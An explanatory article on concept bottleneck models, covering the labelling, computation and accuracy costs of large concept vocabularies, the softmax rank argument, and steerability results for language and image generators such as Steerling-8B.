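# The cost of large concept vocabularies in interpretable generative models

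## How a concept bottleneck works and where its costs arise

A concept bottleneck is a layer in a neural network that represents the input as concepts a person can name, such as "red breast" or "formal tone", before the network computes an output. Each concept has one variable, so a person can see which concepts the network used and change one to see its effect on the output. The full set of concepts a model can use is its concept vocabulary.

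Most early work put such layers into classifiers, which pick one answer from a fixed list and often manage with ten or a hundred concepts. Generative models, which write text or draw images, seem to need many more, and every concept has to be found, labelled, stored and computed. Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, probably has the largest vocabulary of labelled concepts of any published model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report 33,732 of them in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work for Guide Labs, and most of the figures about the model are theirs.

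### The classifier form

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) revived an older idea and gave it the form that later work builds on. A function $g$ maps an input $x$ to $k$ concept scores, and a second, usually simple, function $f$ maps those scores to a label, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$. The scores are called a bottleneck because $f$ receives only them and can't use any information about the input that they leave out.

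In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model with five concepts has to decide whether a red bird in a photograph is a cardinal or a scarlet tanager.

| Concept | Score from the photograph | Weight for "cardinal" | Weight for "tanager" |
|---|---|---|---|
| red breast | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |
| crest | 0.8 | 3 | −2 |
| cone-shaped bill | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| black wings | 0.1 | −2 | 3 |
| webbed feet | 0.2 | −1 | −1 |

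Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives 4.5 for "cardinal" and 0.3 for "tanager", which the standard conversion turns into a probability of about 98.5% for the cardinal. Suppose the scores are wrong, and a birdwatcher can see black wings and no crest in the photograph. She sets "crest" to 0 and "black wings" to 1, the totals become 0.3 and 4.6, and the model's answer changes to "tanager". Koh and colleagues simulated this kind of correction on knee x-rays, where a model with ten concepts grades arthritis from 0 to 3. Supplying the true values of two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

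Training needs two losses, meaning two numbers that the procedure tries to make small. The task loss is high when the model gives the right label a low probability. The concept loss does the same for each concept, and to compute it someone must have recorded which concepts are present in each training example. Such a record is a concept label. If the bird really is a cardinal, with the top three concepts present and the other two absent, the task loss in the example is 0.015 and the concept losses add up to 1.01 (each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the truth). The combined objective is

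$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{concept loss},$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter. At $\lambda = 1$ the total is 1.03 and almost all of the pressure is on getting the concepts right. At $\lambda = 0.01$ it is 0.025, and the task accounts for more than half. Koh and colleagues settled on 1 for x-rays and 0.01 for birds. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used the same two values and warned that results depend heavily on the choice.

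### What changes when the output is text or an image

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes the token there and its context. The output layer holds another list of the same length for every token the model could produce. To score a token, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The model then turns this score, called a logit, into a probability by comparing it with the logits of all the other tokens. Koh and colleagues' bird classifier chooses once among 200 species, while Steerling-8B chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens at every position.

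Most language models learn by predicting the next token. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the loss is high when the actual next token had a low probability. These models generate text from left to right, one token at a time.

Steerling-8B uses masked text diffusion, which replaces a random share of the tokens with blanks and trains the model to restore them. To generate text, the model starts from blanks and fills them in over several rounds, often several tokens per round.

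Image diffusion adds random noise to a picture in small steps until little of the picture is left, and trains a network to undo the steps. The trained network then produces a new image by starting from pure noise.

In all three cases the task loss becomes the model's ordinary generation loss, and the concept loss changes little. The harder problem is that drawing a bird and the branch it sits on takes more information than a list of concepts chosen to tell species apart provides. Koh and colleagues had already considered incomplete lists and suggested a side channel that carries information from input to output around the concepts. They noted that a user who switches off "crest" can then no longer be sure the crest is gone, because the side channel may carry it too. Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, added learned, unlabelled capacity alongside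 the labelled concepts and trained it to stay distinct from them.

### Named part, unnamed part and residual

Steerling-8B goes one step further and splits the hidden state in three:

$$h = \text{named part} + \text{unnamed part} + \text{residual}.$$

Named concepts are defined by people before training and taught to the model with labels. Unnamed concepts are variables that the model learns without labels to capture what the named ones miss. Every concept has a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the hidden state $h$, and an activation between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the concept is present. The named part is the sum of the named concepts' directions, each multiplied by its activation, and the unnamed part is built the same way. The residual is what remains after subtracting both parts from $h$.

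Because the output layer only multiplies and adds, the logit $\ell_y$ of any token $y$ splits along the same lines. Write $k_i$ and $K_i$ for the activation and direction of named concept $i$, $u_j$ and $U_j$ for those of unnamed concept $j$, $\varepsilon$ for the residual, and $W_y$ for the output layer's list for token $y$. Then

$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y,$$

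where the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add". Here is a toy case, again with invented numbers: a hidden state of only two numbers, $h = (3, 2)$, two named concepts, and the token "goal" with $W = (2, 0.5)$. "Football" has direction $(2, 0)$ and activation 0.9; "law" has direction $(-1, 2)$ and activation 0.2.

| Component | Its piece of the hidden state | Contribution to the logit of "goal" |
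|---|---|---|
| football | (1.8, 0) | 3.6 |
| law | (−0.2, 0.4) | −0.2 |
| unnamed part | (1.0, 1.2) | 2.6 |
| residual | (0.4, 0.4) | 1.0 |
| total | (3, 2) | 7.0 |

Multiplying $h$ by $W$ directly also gives $3 \times 2 + 2 \times 0.5 = 7$. The result is exact, and setting "football" to zero while holding everything else fixed would lower the logit by exactly 3.6. Changing the output by raising or lowering a concept inside the model is called steering. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) uses the same kind of linear connection and tests steering by increasing the activation of a "sport" unit and checking whether the text becomes about sport.

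The sum is exact because the residual is defined as whatever makes it come out right, so the equation would hold even if "football" had a random direction and a meaningless activation. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that if the residual does most of the predicting, the breakdown is correct but uninformative. Whether the "football" variable has anything to do with football depends on the labels and on training. The sum also starts from the activations, so it does not show how the layers below computed them. It works only if a linear output layer directly follows the bottleneck. The image generators of Ismail and colleagues have many further layers after the bottleneck, so a user can change a concept and look at the new picture but cannot add up the concepts' contributions to a pixel.

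### Four numbers that are easy to confuse

Vocabulary size is the number of concepts a model could use. The bird classifier has 112 concepts, and Steerling-8B has 33,732 named concepts, or about 135,000 including unnamed ones.

A prediction can use far fewer concepts than the vocabulary contains. The bird classifier uses all 112 scores in every decision, but Steerling-8B, in its later training stages, keeps only the 32 strongest named and 128 strongest unnamed concepts at each position. This is called sparse activation.

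The number of labels per example is a property of the training data, not the model. Every bird photograph has 112 values, each marking a concept as present or absent. The text for Steerling-8B is divided into chunks, usually a few sentences long. Each chunk has a list of the concepts found in it, but the list doesn't record which concepts a reader would rule out. Madsen and colleagues had 12.2 million concept labels checked over a sample of 2.93 million chunks, or about four per chunk. The annotator model, which assigns labels in place of people, produced 4.93 million labels for 597,000 chunks, or about eight per chunk. So a passage may have only a handful of labels even when the vocabulary contains tens of thousands of concepts.

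The share of a prediction that comes from named concepts also varies. In the bird classifier it is 100% by design. In the "goal" example, named concepts contribute 3.4 of 7.0, or 49%. The corresponding measure for Steerling-8B, which its developers call concept contribution, adds the sizes of the named and unnamed contributions and divides by the total including the residual. For "goal" that gives 86%, which is much higher than the share explained in human terms because it includes unnamed concepts, which have no agreed meaning.

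### Where the costs arise

Someone first has to decide what the concepts are. This work grows with the size of the vocabulary and the range of subjects it must cover. Birds required almost no work, because the standard collection of photographs came with 312 attributes. Even in a narrow field, the number of concepts grows quickly, since each wing colour, such as red or brown, needs its own variable.

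Koh and colleagues single out labelling as the drawback of the method. In the worst case, the number of labels needed is the number of concepts multiplied by the number of examples. Checking 312 attributes on 11,788 photographs takes about 3.7 million judgements, and these turned out to be noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, for example, all crows are labelled as having black wings. They also dropped attributes found in too few species (fewer than ten, according to *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022)), which reduced the 312 attributes to 112. A table of 200 species by 112 attributes, with 22,400 entries, then describes the whole collection. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) points out that the majority vote introduces artifacts of its own, since every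 photograph of a species now has the same labels, whatever the individual bird looks like.

Neither shortcut works for text. Passages don't come sorted into 200 kinds with fixed properties, and dropping rare concepts would defeat the purpose of a large vocabulary. Steerling-8B's training text runs to about 11 billion chunks. Checking each chunk for every named concept would take some 370 trillion yes-or-no judgements, so any workable scheme has a machine list only the concepts that are present. Covering rare concepts also requires more text. If a concept appears in one chunk out of 100,000, collecting a hundred examples means going through about ten million chunks.

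The number of extra parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, depends on the size of the vocabulary, not on the amount of training data. In the Steerling-8B design, each named concept needs one list of numbers to detect it and another for its direction, both as long as the hidden state. Doubling the named vocabulary therefore doubles this part of the model. Training computation depends on both vocabulary size and the amount of data, because the model computes with these lists for every token it trains on.

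A trained model needs no more concept labels, but it has to score the concepts for every token it generates. Sparse activation reduces this computation less than one might expect, because the model has to score the whole vocabulary before it can select the 32 strongest concepts.

Lost predictive quality is harder to place because it has no simple relation to either scale. On x-rays, Koh and colleagues found no loss. Their best bottleneck models had an error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network, and one version matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data, which could offset some of the expense of labelling. On birds, the ordinary network got the species wrong 17.5% of the time, compared with 24.3% for a bottleneck that learned its concepts first and the species afterwards, and 19.9% for one that learned both together.

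Letting the task reshape the concepts closed most of the gap, but it can also make the concept variables match their names less closely. When Koh and colleagues turned $\lambda$ down to 0.01 on the x-rays, replacing the model's concept scores with the true values made its predictions slightly worse, because the variables no longer matched their names well enough for a correction to help. A related fault is leakage, where a concept variable carries information beyond the concept it is named for. In either case a model can look accurate while its explanations deteriorate, so accuracy alone doesn't show what is lost by using a bottleneck.

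There is also a small theoretical result on vocabulary size. Koh and colleagues compared a bottleneck with ordinary regression in a simplified linear setting with $d$ input variables and $k$ concepts. With plenty of data, the bottleneck's avoidable error, as a fraction of the ordinary model's, is at most

$$s + (1 - s)\,\frac{k}{d}.$$

Here $s$ is the variance of the noise in the concepts divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise in the labels to be predicted. If the concepts are a tenth as noisy as the labels, $s$ is 1/11, and a model with a vocabulary one hundredth the size of the input is guaranteed to have at most 10% of the ordinary model's avoidable error. At half the size of the input, the limit rises to 55%, and at equal size no reduction is guaranteed. Language models are very different from linear regression, so these percentages don't carry over to them.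 But the result suggests that some of the early success of concept bottlenecks came from having few concepts, each cleanly labelled.

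## Why open-ended generation needs thousands of concepts

Steerling-8B chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens at each position. Seventeen yes-or-no variables are enough to give each token its own combination of values, because they can combine in $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ ways. The number of tokens therefore doesn't explain why a concept vocabulary would need thousands of entries.

The 17 variables are useless as concepts, though. The fifth would be on for every token whose number has a 1 in the fifth place, perhaps "goal", "the" and a closing bracket, and off for "goals". Madsen and colleagues count something as a concept only if a domain expert with enough context could recognise it in a piece of text, and no expert could recognise the fifth variable this way.

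The code also fails when a model has to spread its probability over several tokens, as a language model does at almost every position. A smaller version has two variables and four tokens, whose codes are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If the output layer multiplies the two entries of each code by scores $a$ and $b$ and adds the results, the four logits are $a+b$, $a-b$, $b-a$ and $-a-b$. These scores can pick out any single token. For example, with $a = b = 5$ the first token's logit is 10 and the others are 0 or less. But no values of $a$ and $b$ make the first and last tokens equally likely and both likelier than the middle two. The first and last logits are opposites, so they are equal only when both are zero, and then at least one of the middle logits is zero or higher. A more complicated readout could look up the right pair of tokens in a table, but then nobody could read off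 what each variable contributed. The model needs many concepts because its variables must be recognisable and its readout must also be simple.

### The rank argument

A model's logits form a table with one row for every possible context and one column for every token. The rank of the table is the smallest number of basic rows that can be scaled and added to produce every row. If the logits are a linear function of $k$ concept scores, every row is a weighted sum of the same $k$ basic rows, one per concept, so the rank is at most $k$. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every entry in a row. This requires at most one more basic row, consisting only of ones, so the rank of the log-probability table is at most $k + 1$.

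Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) worked this out for ordinary language models in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*. The softmax is the function that turns logits into probabilities, and the "bottleneck" is the length of the hidden state. Their mathematics also applies to models with named concepts, because a model that predicts only from $k$ concepts through a linear readout has, in effect, a hidden state of length $k$.

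A model with a single concept can only scale one fixed pattern of word preferences. Suppose "formal tone", when fully active, raises "purchase" over "buy" by 2 and "assist" over "help" by 3. At half strength the differences are 1 and 1.5, and the ratio stays the same in every other context. The model therefore can't strongly favour "purchase" in a contract while staying neutral between "assist" and "help". Adding a concept for commerce would make this possible, and each further concept with a direction of its own allows one more independent pattern.

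The remaining premise is that the true table for natural language has a rank far above $k$. Nobody can compute that table, and Yang and colleagues call the premise a hypothesis. They note that "korea" often follows "north" in an article on international politics but rarely in a textbook on US domestic history, and argue that such subtle dependence on context should make it hard to construct one row from others. A low rank would also mean that weighted sums of a few hundred basic meanings could produce all other meanings, and they knew of nothing in linguistics or cognitive science that suggests such a set exists.

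Their experiments support the premise only weakly. On a standard collection of text with a 10,000-word vocabulary, they measured a rank of 400 for an ordinary model, exactly the length of its hidden state. They scored predictions by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Averaging 3 softmax distributions instead of using one gave a rank of 6,467 and a perplexity of 58.6, and averaging 15 gave a rank of 9,981 and a perplexity of 56.0. But a control model that mixed hidden states before a single softmax had a perplexity of 57.6 with a rank of only 280. It predicted better than the model with a rank of 6,467, so rank can't be the main reason these models perform differently.

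Later work gives better estimates of how much width is enough. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, froze several trained language models and gave them new output layers of limited rank. Predictions became noticeably worse when the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. They also tabulated which tokens follow each four-token sequence in three text collections. Reproducing these tables with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions halved the error, but the error became negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000. This higher range is probably too high for language. A sequence that occurs once in the data gets a row with all its probability on one token, so the rank partly reflects how many different tokens appear.

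Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, trained eight models of about two billion parameters that differed only in the rank of the output layer, from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model learned 16 times faster, reaching in 700 million tokens the loss that the rank-32 model reached in 11 billion. Even the last doubling, from 2,048 to 4,096, raised the average benchmark score by 0.55 points. Training could give the variables in these narrow layers any meaning, so a model that could predict only from 32 named concepts would probably do worse than the rank-32 model.

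Godey and Artzi argue that the narrow models were held back by training rather than by what they could represent. They prove that a hidden state of two numbers is enough, in principle, to give the most likely token its correct probability in every context. But during training, the error signal covers every token in the vocabulary and has to pass back through the narrow layer, where 95–99% of its magnitude is lost in existing models. In one experiment, a model with 576 hidden dimensions failed to properly learn an artificial language of 131,072 symbols in which each text repeats a single symbol, although a solution exists. A few dozen concepts are too few for a concept bottleneck, whether the narrow layer can't represent good predictions or can't learn them.

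### Ways around the limit

An unnamed channel removes the limit. In Steerling-8B the logits depend on named concepts, unnamed concepts and a residual, so their rank can reach the full length of the hidden state even if there are only ten named concepts. The rank argument therefore sets a minimum only for a model that predicts from named concepts alone. With an unnamed channel, a small vocabulary reduces how much of the output can be explained rather than its accuracy, because most of what determines the output has no name. How much a given model relies on the unexplained part has to be measured, for instance by removing the residual and checking how much the predictions worsen.

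A nonlinear readout also avoids the bound, as the mixture of 15 softmaxes did with hidden vectors of only 280 numbers. Image generators avoid it too, because many layers follow the bottleneck. But the output is then no longer an exact sum of each concept's contribution. In a mixture, raising "football" changes all 15 distributions and their weights, so its effect on the token "goal" depends on every other active concept. According to Godey and Artzi, a nonlinear output layer also doesn't fix the training problem, because the error signal still passes back through the same few numbers.

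The strongest objection, given recent work, is that an exact match is unnecessary. Yang and colleagues proved that a narrow model must be wrong in some context, but the error might be tiny or affect only tokens that rarely occur. Basri and Jacobs (2026) show in *The SoftMax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that even a random output layer can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of the most likely tokens. They doubt that the bottleneck limits large language models much.

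Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, studied larger tables, whose rows are openings of texts and whose columns are possible continuations. Low-rank tables approximated them well, and the error fell steadily as the rank rose from 5 to 500. For OLMo-7b, an open language model, the size of the $i$-th most important pattern in the table was roughly proportional to $i^{-0.536}$. If that held throughout a table with 10,000 rows, 5 patterns would account for about 30% of the table's total squared size, 50 for 55% and 500 for 76%, with thousands of smaller patterns sharing the rest. These tables come from models, which have narrow output layers to begin with, so they can't show that language itself has a low rank.

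The question is still open. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (October 2026) treats the bottleneck as a partial limit in practice and adds a second prediction path to relieve it. On the evidence so far, a linear readout needs several hundred to a few thousand variables before its width stops being an obvious handicap.

The argument can justify at most as many concepts as the hidden state has dimensions. In an 8-billion-parameter model with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the logits have a rank of at most 4,096, however many concepts feed into them. Once 4,096 concepts have independent directions, they can reproduce any hidden state, and adding another doesn't raise the rank. Steerling-8B has more than eight times that many named concepts, so most of its vocabulary needs a different justification.

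### Coverage and the long tail

Three numbers can specify any colour on a screen, yet people use words such as "turquoise" and "mustard" because one specific word is easier to understand than three numbers. Similarly, a set of 4,096 directions can reproduce every hidden state, but a typical state might then be a mixture of thousands of them. With a larger set of more specific directions, a handful may be enough for each state.

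Trained networks may already represent many concepts while using only a few at a time. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions. These directions interfere with one another only slightly, so the network can have many of them as long as few are active at once.

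How many specific concepts are worth having depends on what people write about, and topics in text have a long tail. Under Zipf's law, a common rule of thumb, the $n$-th most common item occurs about $1/n$ times as often as the most common one. The table shows what this would mean if there were exactly a million concepts and a model named the most common ones first.

| Named concepts | Share of all concept occurrences covered | Occurrences of the rarest named concept, per million |
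|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 695 |
| 1,000 | 52% | 69 |
| 10,000 | 68% | 7 |
| 100,000 | 84% | 0.7 |

Each tenfold extension of the vocabulary adds the same 16 percentage points, but requires people to find and label ten times as many concepts, most of them rarer than any already included. The vocabulary never becomes complete, though at some size the next concept is no longer worth the effort of adding it.

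Guide Labs' data have such a tail. An annotator model used about 14 million different free-form tags to describe 44 million chunks, and only around 1 million of them appeared more than 15 times. Many rare tags are just different wordings of the same idea ("missing pet", "missing dog"), so there are far fewer than 14 million concepts. Madsen and colleagues grouped the tags, trying group counts from 100 to 100,000, then filtered and merged the groups to get 33,732 concepts. That figure depends on how finely they chose to divide the subject matter.

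### Concept frequency and dictionary size

The best-known measurement of how a concept's rarity affects vocabulary size comes from Anthropic's 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized language model. Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite another model's hidden states as sums of a few learned directions. Their dictionaries, or sets of learned directions, had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries, all learned without labels. Many entries were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million usable ones in the largest dictionary.

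Templeton and colleagues then looked for entries that represented particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 names in each category. For each name, they gave the model a phrase containing it and took the five most active entries. Claude described what each entry responded to, and a person judged whether the description was specific to the concept. Elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had an entry, while rarely mentioned ones did not.

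In all three dictionaries, the chance that a concept had an entry passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of usable entries. For the largest dictionary, that frequency is a little rarer than once in 12 million tokens. Extrapolating, Templeton and colleagues expected that a concept found once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion usable entries. If each concept must also appear a fixed number of times in the training data, the amount of data has to grow in proportion to the concept's rarity. Since computation depends on the product of dictionary size and the amount of data, reaching concepts ten times rarer would take about a hundred times as much computation.

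A dictionary of 34 million entries still had gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found entries for only about 60% of them. This is partly because some of a larger dictionary's additional entries subdivide subjects that smaller dictionaries already cover. For example, one entry for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest.

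These numbers don't carry over directly to a named vocabulary. By the same rule, 33,732 entries learned without labels would cover only concepts that occur at least about once in 34,000 tokens. Labels let people assign a variable to a much rarer concept if they can collect enough examples of it. The rule describes what a network learns when only frequency guides it, so it is more relevant to unnamed concepts. Templeton and colleagues also couldn't separate the effect of a concept's frequency in the autoencoder's training data from the effect of its frequency in Claude's, because the two datasets were so similar.

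Later studies found an effect in the same direction but didn't test the one-to-one rule. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised sparse autoencoders for rare concepts, which ordinary ones represent poorly. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used bird photographs that also appear in work on concept bottleneck classifiers. Very few of the birds have purple underparts, and the autoencoder learned no variable for that attribute. None of the four images retrieved for the closest matching variable showed a bird with purple underparts.

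The same work also shows that match counts can mislead and that more entries don't automatically mean more recognisable concepts. When its researchers enlarged an untrained autoencoder from 128 to 4,096 entries, its score for matching named attributes rose steadily, because more entries offer more chances of a lucky match. After they subtracted this baseline, one type of autoencoder did best at 512 entries and got worse beyond that, while another improved up to 2,048. Lucky matches are less likely to explain the Anthropic result, where a person had to agree that an entry was specifically about, say, the element in question.

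A vocabulary can also represent a concept it has no entry for by combining other entries. Templeton and colleagues note that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. Even 1,000 concepts form almost 500,000 pairs, which is the best reason to think that a few thousand well-chosen general concepts could describe much of what people write. The drawback is that relying on combinations makes it harder to change the output precisely. Turning down "in New York state" to stop a model from mentioning New York City would also affect Buffalo and Albany.

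### Why images can manage with fewer

A text model has to assign accurate probabilities at every token. In a 500-token answer, a bottleneck like Steerling-8B's acts at 500 positions, and the concepts that matter may change from one sentence to the next. An image generator can use the same few concepts to describe the whole picture, applying its bottleneck once per picture, or once per noise-removal step in a diffusion model.

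Randomness also plays different roles in image and text models. A diffusion model that generates the pixels of a 256 by 256 image directly, in three colours, starts from 196,608 random numbers. If the concepts specify a red bird on a branch, the noise can determine the positions of the twigs and feathers, and the later layers turn it into plausible detail. Few users mind that those details have no names. In a text model, randomness only selects among tokens whose probabilities the model has already computed. Details in text are also more often things a reader would want explained, such as a date, a dosage or the name of a court.

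For narrow collections such as faces or birds, a short list of concepts covers most of what people want to specify. A generator meant to draw anything a user can describe has to cover the same long tail of subjects as a language model. Noise can supply the texture of a harpsichord, but someone who wants to find or adjust "harpsichord" inside the model needs a variable for it.

### When a few concepts are enough

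The case for thousands of concepts depends on people wanting to explain or control whatever the model might produce, and many want much less. A company that runs a customer-service model may only care whether replies are polite and free of insults, and two named concepts with a large unnamed channel would be enough. Neither the rank argument nor the long tail gives it a reason to add more. Earlier researchers built small concept sets for particular tasks, such as the topics world, sport, business and technology for sorting news articles. Madsen and colleagues praise the quality of the labels but consider such sets far too narrow for a model trained on web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing.

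Labelling also becomes manageable with only two concepts. Checking both in each of 100,000 passages takes 200,000 judgements, so people can label the passages by hand and argue about the borderline cases. The unnamed channel may still carry information about rudeness, just as a side channel could for the bird's crest.

The company gives up the ability to investigate problems it did not foresee. If the model recommends a dangerous drug dose, an engineer who suspects that it confused human and veterinary medicine will find no variable for either.

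## Generative models with few named concepts

Researchers have built several generators with a short list of named concepts and an unnamed channel for everything else. The shortest lists have two concepts, for writing positive or negative reviews, and the longest has 718, for designing proteins. The labels came with an existing dataset or a program could produce them, so nobody had to create the lists from scratch. The unnamed channel protects the quality of the output, but it also lets the model generate without using the named concepts at all.

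### Image generators trained around their concepts

Ismail and colleagues put a bottleneck into three kinds of image generator: a diffusion model, a generative adversarial network (GAN) and a variational autoencoder (VAE). A GAN turns a list of random numbers into an image in one pass, and learns by competing with a second network trained to tell its images from real ones. A VAE learns to compress images into short lists of numbers and rebuild them, and generates new images from random lists.

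In all three models, the first part of the network computes a hidden state, the bottleneck rewrites it in terms of concepts, and the last part turns the result into an image. The bottleneck sits at the generator's input in a GAN, at the start of the decoder in a VAE, and in the middle of the denoising network in a diffusion model.

For each image, the network computes two lists of numbers per named concept in the bottleneck, one for "present" and one for "absent". A small classifier uses them to estimate the probability that the concept is present, and the bottleneck averages the two lists, weighting "present" by that probability and "absent" by the remainder. Suppose, for illustration, that the lists for "smiling" are (2, 1) for "present" and (−1, 0) for "absent", and the probability is 0.7. The mixture is 0.7 × (2, 1) + 0.3 × (−1, 0) = (1.1, 0.7). A user who wants a smile sets the probability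 to 1, and the last part of the network receives (2, 1) instead. The unnamed channel is one more list of the same length, so a model with eight named concepts passes on nine lists.

Training minimises three losses together:

$$\text{task loss} + \alpha \times \text{concept loss} + \beta \times \text{orthogonality loss}.$$

The new loss, the orthogonality loss, is the average absolute value of the cosine similarity between the unnamed list and each named list. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two lists divided by the product of their lengths as arrows, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the unnamed list is (1, 2), its similarity to (1.1, 0.7) is 0.86, and the loss pushes it towards a perpendicular list such as (−0.7, 1.1). This is meant to keep the unnamed channel from repeating the named concepts.

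Most of the labels came from existing collections. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has 40 labelled attributes such as "smiling" and "wavy hair". Ismail and colleagues trained some models on all 40 and others on the eight that divide the photographs most evenly. For birds, they used the ten most balanced attributes.

To test control, they generated 1,000 images without a given concept, switched the concept on, regenerated the images, and used a separate classifier to check whether the concept appeared. They call the success rate steerability. The table compares it with the rate for the best conventional method for each generator, which either gives the generator the desired attributes as an extra input or uses a classifier to guide generation.

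| Generator | Birds, 10 concepts: bottleneck / conventional | Faces, 8 concepts | Faces, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 21.3% / 18.5% | 25.6% / 9.2% | 23.1% / 2.9% |
| Diffusion | 14.8% / 2.7% | 13.8% / 7.2% | 12.6% / 5.4% |
| VAE | 10.7% / 1.2% | 16.3% / 5.9% | 15.5% / 5.3% |

The bottleneck performs best in every cell, and its performance drops very little from 8 to 40 concepts. But even in the best result, about three out of four edits fail. These are averages, and success varies widely between concepts. With the bottleneck GAN, switching on "male" worked 54% of the time and "mouth open" only 8%, compared with 14% for a conventional GAN. When Ismail and colleagues changed five attributes at once, the conventional GAN scored 55% and theirs scored 36%.

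Adding the bottleneck hardly changed image quality. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated and real images are more alike. The FID went from 9.0 to 9.1 for a GAN, from 9.1 to 9.3 for a diffusion model and from 8.4 to 8.2 for a VAE. This was mostly due to the unnamed channel. When Ismail and colleagues removed it from a GAN, the FID rose to 44.1 and steerability fell from 25.6% to 16.5%, so eight facial attributes are far from enough to generate a face. Madsen and colleagues similarly kept the residual in Steerling-8B because predictions became much worse without it.

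The largest vocabulary in this work has 155 concepts, covering artistic styles, famous people and fictional characters. Ismail and colleagues found them by filtering a large collection of captioned web images and kept only concepts with at least 2,500 images, which excludes rarer ones. Training the diffusion model with this vocabulary took the equivalent of 240 hours on one Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. The researchers illustrate its control with sample pictures in different styles rather than a success rate, so the measured results only cover vocabularies of up to 40 concepts.

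A GAN trained on faces reached the same steerability when only about 20% of the photographs had labels, because it could still use the unlabelled ones to learn to draw faces. However, a model also learns from wrong labels. When Ismail and colleagues deliberately swapped the labels for the painters Thomas Kinkade and Vincent van Gogh, asking for one produced the style of the other. A person can find such a mistake by trying each named concept in turn, but this takes far longer with thousands of concepts than with four.

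### Adding a bottleneck to a finished generator

Training a generator from scratch is wasteful if a good one already exists. In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) freeze the existing generator and train only a small network inserted in the middle of it.

Their concept-bottleneck autoencoder (CB-AE) has an encoder that converts the generator's hidden state into concept scores plus 40 numbers not tied to named concepts, and a decoder that rebuilds the hidden state from them. The rest of the generator then generates the image from the rebuilt state. During training, one set of losses penalises differences between the original and rebuilt hidden states and images, and another penalises wrong concept scores. A third set trains the decoder to respond to edits. For these losses, the training procedure flips a concept, say from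 "not smiling" to "smiling", generates the image and penalises the network if a classifier still finds no smile.

The concept controller is simpler because it keeps only the encoder. To add a smile, a search procedure makes many small changes to the hidden state until the encoder's "smiling" score rises, and the generator turns the changed state into an image. The same search works with the full autoencoder.

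| | Trained from scratch | CB-AE | Concept controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN training (StyleGAN2), V100-hours | 50 | 14 | 6 |
| Diffusion training, V100-hours | 240 | 29.5 | 8.3 |
| Parameters to train (StyleGAN2) | 24.8 million | 1.6 million | 0.8 million |
| Steerability, basic GAN, 8 face concepts | 25.6% | 47.1% | 50.8% |

With the search procedure, the CB-AE's steerability rises to 59.9%. The left-hand column needs some caution. Kulkarni and colleagues took the 25.6% from the original publication because they couldn't reproduce the earlier results with the released code. For most generators, they also used the ordinary generator's training time as the figure for training from scratch. The time saved is therefore mainly time that someone else has already spent training a generator, and the saving disappears if no suitable generator exists.

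The method also needs no hand-labelled photographs while the bottleneck is training, because the frozen generator produces the training images and another model labels them. Kulkarni and colleagues tried three sources of labels on 256-by-256-pixel faces. The first was CLIP, a model trained on captioned images that can score how well any phrase fits a picture, so it needs only the concepts' names. The second was CLIP adjusted with 128 labelled photographs, and the third was a set of classifiers trained on a fully labelled collection.

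| Source of labels | Concept accuracy | Steerability | Steerability with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, concept names only | 67% | 21% | 29% |
| CLIP with 128 labelled photographs | 76% | 22% | 39% |
| Classifiers trained on labelled photographs | 86% | 40% | 62% |

The main results use the trained classifiers, so they still depend on hand-labelled photographs. Without them, steerability falls by roughly half. CLIP's 67% accuracy is not much better than guessing for attributes that about half of all faces have. However, only 128 photographs, used with the search procedure, recover about a third of the lost steerability.

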